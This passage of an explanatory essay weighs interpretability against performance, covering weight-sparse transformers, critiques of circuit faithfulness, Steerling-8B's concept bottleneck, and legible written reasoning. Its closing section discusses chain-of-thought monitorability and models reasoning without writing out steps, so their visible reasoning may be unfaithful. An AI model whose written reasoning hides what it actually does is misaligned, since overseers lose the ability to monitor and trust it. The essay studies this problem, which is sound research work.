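|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1,600 | 1× |
| Moderate | 2.10 | 400 | 2.3× |
| Strict | 2.30 | 100 | 10× |

The last column assumes that loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.06, about the rate that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) measured for ordinary models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The moderate constraint raises loss by 5%, which at this rate is equivalent to more than doubling the compute needed to reach a given loss. The effect looks small in loss but large in compute because loss falls slowly as compute grows. A hundredfold increase in compute lowers it by only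 about 24%.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights (the network's learned parameters, not its attention weights) are zero. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, each neuron connects to many others and often responds to several unrelated things. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a neuron with only a few connections would have to do something simpler that a person could follow.

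After every training update, their procedure keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix contained 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and the procedure kept half of them, it would keep 0.9 and −0.7. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The number of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

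The models were trained on Python code. To measure how interpretable they were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a program. One task is to close a string with the right quotation mark, single or double, and another is to determine whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value and required a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Their measure of interpretability was the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

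At equal loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The price depends on what one holds fixed:

- With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but raises the loss.
- With the number of nonzero weights fixed, making the network wider improves both the loss and the circuits. Sparsity then looks free, although the wider network takes more compute to train.
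- With capability fixed, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones, both to train and to run.

Extra training data doesn't remove the trade-off between performance and interpretability either. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a developer who uses more data to catch up with a dense model loses some interpretability.

Larger models offer better combinations of loss and circuit size. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. Part of the problem is that graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built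 chips couldn't make sparse models as efficient as dense ones.

### How one model closes a quotation

The circuit for choosing the closing quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. (A node is a single neuron or one entry of the vectors that the layers pass along.) It works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, two neurons read the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a quotation has started. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
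2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the current position is a positive constant, so the head attends to wherever the detector is active, which is the opening mark.
3. The head copies the type to the current position. A positive value raises the probability of a double mark and a negative value that of a single one.

Suppose the attention score is 8 for the opening mark and 0 for each of nine other tokens. Softmax gives the opening mark a weight of e⁸ / (e⁸ + 9), or about 0.997. If the opening mark is double and its type is encoded as +1, the head passes on almost exactly +1.

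An attention map of this head would correctly highlight the opening mark, but it wouldn't show what the head copies from it, as the circuit does. However, this task uses only nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's main components and the rest of the network. Some of the components also respond to other things in ordinary code, so the account is complete for this task but doesn't cover everything the components do.

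A second circuit provides better evidence that understanding a circuit is useful. The model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Anyone who knows this can predict that a very long list will dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model makes this mistake, as do dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unfamiliar error is a much harder test than producing a diagram that looks sensible. But each of the three circuits they examined by hand took a researcher roughly a day, and they chose those three because they looked simple.

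Gao and colleagues also tried to avoid losing performance by using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate internal values between the two models. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. If this worked at scale, users could keep the dense model's performance, but they would have to check that the sparse model explains the dense one faithfully.

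### Checking the circuits and the weights

A small circuit is useful only if it shows what the complete model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated most of the reduction in circuit size on simple English stories, though the reduction was small and inconsistent on one of three tasks. Drori also found that the search for small circuits can produce circuits the model doesn't use.

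In one task, a sentence mentions two people and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori's search used only sentences with a man and a woman. A circuit can get these right by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender, but that rule fails whenever both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on that rule, yet the search often returned a circuit that got nearly all of them wrong. In another case, the model's attention head focused on the person's name, while the same head in the extracted circuit attended equally to every word, and the circuit used a different method to get the right answer.

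Drori removed parts of the model by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average, and Drori accepts that averages might have given more faithful circuits. Drori's objection is to the way circuits are searched for, so it doesn't settle whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand. But circuit size is a risky measure on its own, because a researcher can improve the score by finding smaller circuits that explain the model less well.

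In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid this problem by removing one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model. They record where in a large text the predictions change most. A language model then uses those places to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

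To test a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, that recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.90 here. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

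The table shows the share of nonzero weights that pass. The last column shows the results of the stricter test, which repeats the scoring on ten new pieces of text and requires a reliably high average.

| Model | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same design | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

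Drori's two models give the cleanest comparison because they share a design and training data. Sparsity raised the share of understandable weights about sixfold on the strict test, and the result didn't depend on searching for a small circuit. But 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model still failed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most of a sparse model's parameters have an explanation if one counts the zeros, which is true but doesn't help explain the nonzero weights. The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Some weights may fail because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens.

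### Concept bottlenecks and Steerling-8B

A concept bottleneck makes only one stage of a model readable. In the original version, the network first estimates human-named concepts, then predicts the answer from those estimates alone, typically with a weighted sum. A bird classifier might estimate "red wing" and "long beak" and add up their contributions to each species. A user can see which concepts led to the answer and correct a wrong estimate, but can't see how the network made the estimates.

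Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, used this idea in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The company also chose the measures of interpretability, so the results need more scrutiny than an independent evaluation would. Madsen and colleagues began by having an automatic system label more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,700 concepts. Steerling has an ordinary transformer body. Just before the output, it splits the body's final vector h into three parts:

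h = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual

The model learns the unlabelled concepts, about 101,000 of them, without being told what they should mean. The residual is whatever remains of h after subtracting both kinds of concept. Because the last layer is linear, each part makes its own contribution to the score of a possible next word. Here is an invented example for the word "goal":

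| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Football" (activation 0.9 × effect 3) | +2.7 |
| "Weather" (activation 0.2 × effect −1) | −0.2 |
| Unlabelled concepts | +1.5 |
| Residual | +0.5 |
| Total score | +4.5 |

This breakdown is exact, as Madsen and colleagues stress, because the residual is defined as the difference. The parts would add up correctly even if the concepts were random, so the size of the residual and the accuracy of the labels are what matter. A concept labelled "sports" could also carry information about gender, to use the paper's example, and its contribution would still be computed correctly.

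Training randomly drops some of the residual to discourage the model from relying on it. Madsen and colleagues considered removing the residual altogether, which would have forced every prediction through the concepts, but they kept it because removing it reduced capability too much in a smaller test model. Although the paper argues that interpretability need not reduce capability, this result is direct evidence of a trade-off, because the stricter bottleneck was more interpretable but performed worse.

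### What Steerling's scaling results show

Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model at several sizes, with and without the concept layer. One kind predicts the next token, and the other, which Steerling uses, is a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens within blocks of text. They conclude that the concept layer causes a small, fixed shift in how loss falls with compute, not a penalty that grows with scale. For the next-token models, loss scaled as compute to the power −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them, so ten times the compute would cut loss by about 13% and 15% respectively.

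This is good evidence against a rapidly growing penalty at small scale. The same library of concepts takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling, so the small models start with a handicap that shrinks as they grow, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. The faster improvement therefore probably doesn't mean that concepts help. Their fitted curves imply that with unlimited compute, the next-token models would reach a lower loss with concepts (1.19) than without them (1.86). That is hard to believe, so the curves probably shouldn't be trusted far beyond the data.

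The paper describes its experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets it lists run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets. Its loss was 2.72, fairly close to the 2.61 predicted from the small models. But Guide Labs didn't train a matching 8-billion-parameter model without concepts, so any estimate of how much concepts reduce performance at that size is an extrapolation.

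Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with other open models instead. They report that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of models trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. The table gives the averages before and after training to follow instructions, each on a different set of benchmarks.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
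| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version is 11% below the average of its peers, which matches the claim. But those peers are two older models that Steerling beats and four others that lead it by 8 to 16 points. After instruction tuning, Steerling is 26% below the average. These gaps don't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in compute, data and design. Some of the gap may come from mistakes unrelated to interpretability, since Madsen and colleagues say they used too little mathematics and code and masked too much of the text late in training. However, the peers all date from early 2025 or earlier, and today's best black boxes are far ahead of them. If the performance lost to interpretability means the gap to the best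 available model, it is much larger than 10%.

### Interpretability scores that rise with scale

More surprisingly, Madsen and colleagues claim that larger models become more interpretable. They measure how accurately the model detects the labelled concepts, how little the labelled and unlabelled concepts overlap, how much of each prediction comes from concepts instead of the residual, and whether each concept favours words that fit its label. All four measures improved with compute in both kinds of model.

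Training directly rewards or encourages the first three. A larger model usually does better at whatever it is trained to do, so improvement on these three is weak evidence that people would understand the model better. Text classifiers trained to match human rationales had the same problem.

The third score, 0.876 for Steerling, is also easy to misread because it counts unlabelled concepts as explained. In the "goal" example, the labelled concepts contribute 2.5 in total, the unlabelled ones 1.5 and the residual 0.5, so the score is (2.5 + 1.5) / 4.5 = 0.89. If the labelled concepts contributed 0.5 and the unlabelled ones 3.5, the score would be the same, but a reader could name the concepts behind only 11% of the prediction instead of 56%.

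The fourth score is more informative because the scaling experiments didn't train for it. A language model rated how well each concept's label matched its favoured words on a scale from 1 to 5, and Steerling averaged 3.77. This supports the claim that many labels are meaningful, but not that people can use them to predict Steerling's answers or catch its mistakes.

To test whether Steerling's concepts causally affect its output, Madsen and colleagues added a concept's direction to the model's internal vectors and checked whether the concept appeared in the text. At the end of the main training run, this introduced the concept more strongly than describing it in the prompt did, but it made the writing worse. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly their directions were added. Further training with directions added this way improved both the concept scores and the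 writing, and in a separate test it hardly changed benchmark performance. So building concepts into a model doesn't guarantee that it will respond to all of them, but a developer can train it to respond better with little effect on benchmark performance.

### Why the two papers disagree

Weight sparsity constrains every step of the computation, while Steerling's concept layer constrains only the last step, and the model can partly bypass that layer through the residual. It isn't surprising, then, that weight sparsity reduces performance more. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. An auditor could use Steerling to see that the concept "football" raised the probability of "goal", but would have to analyze an ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer to find out why "football" was active.

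The comparisons also measure different quantities. Gao and colleagues match models on loss and find a large difference in compute. Madsen and colleagues vary compute and find a small difference in the rate at which loss falls. As the invented table showed, a small increase in loss can correspond to a large increase in compute, so the two results would seem to differ more than they do even if the constraints were the same.

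The researchers also have different goals. Guide Labs wants to sell a model people can use. Leo Gao writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train an interpretable model from scratch is a downside, but that the team accepts it because the method produces very clean circuits. A 1,000-fold loss of efficiency can be acceptable for a small model that researchers study to learn how transformers work, but not for a commercial assistant.

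Both papers could be right about their own kind of interpretability, but neither shows that a model can be made fully transparent with little loss of performance. The obvious next experiment is to apply each paper's measure to the other's models. There is little reason to expect smaller circuits inside Steerling's transformer body, because nothing in its design makes the connections there sparse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, also lists training methods that make features or attention sparse, and each would have its own trade-off between interpretability and performance.

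### Readable written reasoning

Developers can also train language models to make their written reasoning easier to read. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its 2025 model DeepSeek-R1 by rewarding correct answers, the model began mixing languages in its reasoning. The company added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. The reasoning became more readable, but accuracy fell slightly.

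Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found a larger effect in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Training a model only to get school mathematics problems right gave the highest accuracy but made its solutions harder to follow, and people checking them in limited time made nearly twice as many errors. Training it to write solutions that a smaller model could verify kept them readable but lost part of the accuracy gain.

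In both cases, developers gave up some performance for text that people can follow but that may not be faithful. In their November 2026 study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. If that continues, keeping the written reasoning readable may still reduce performance only slightly, while the text accounts for less of what the model does. A developer who measures only the accuracy lost by making the text clearer would miss that change.
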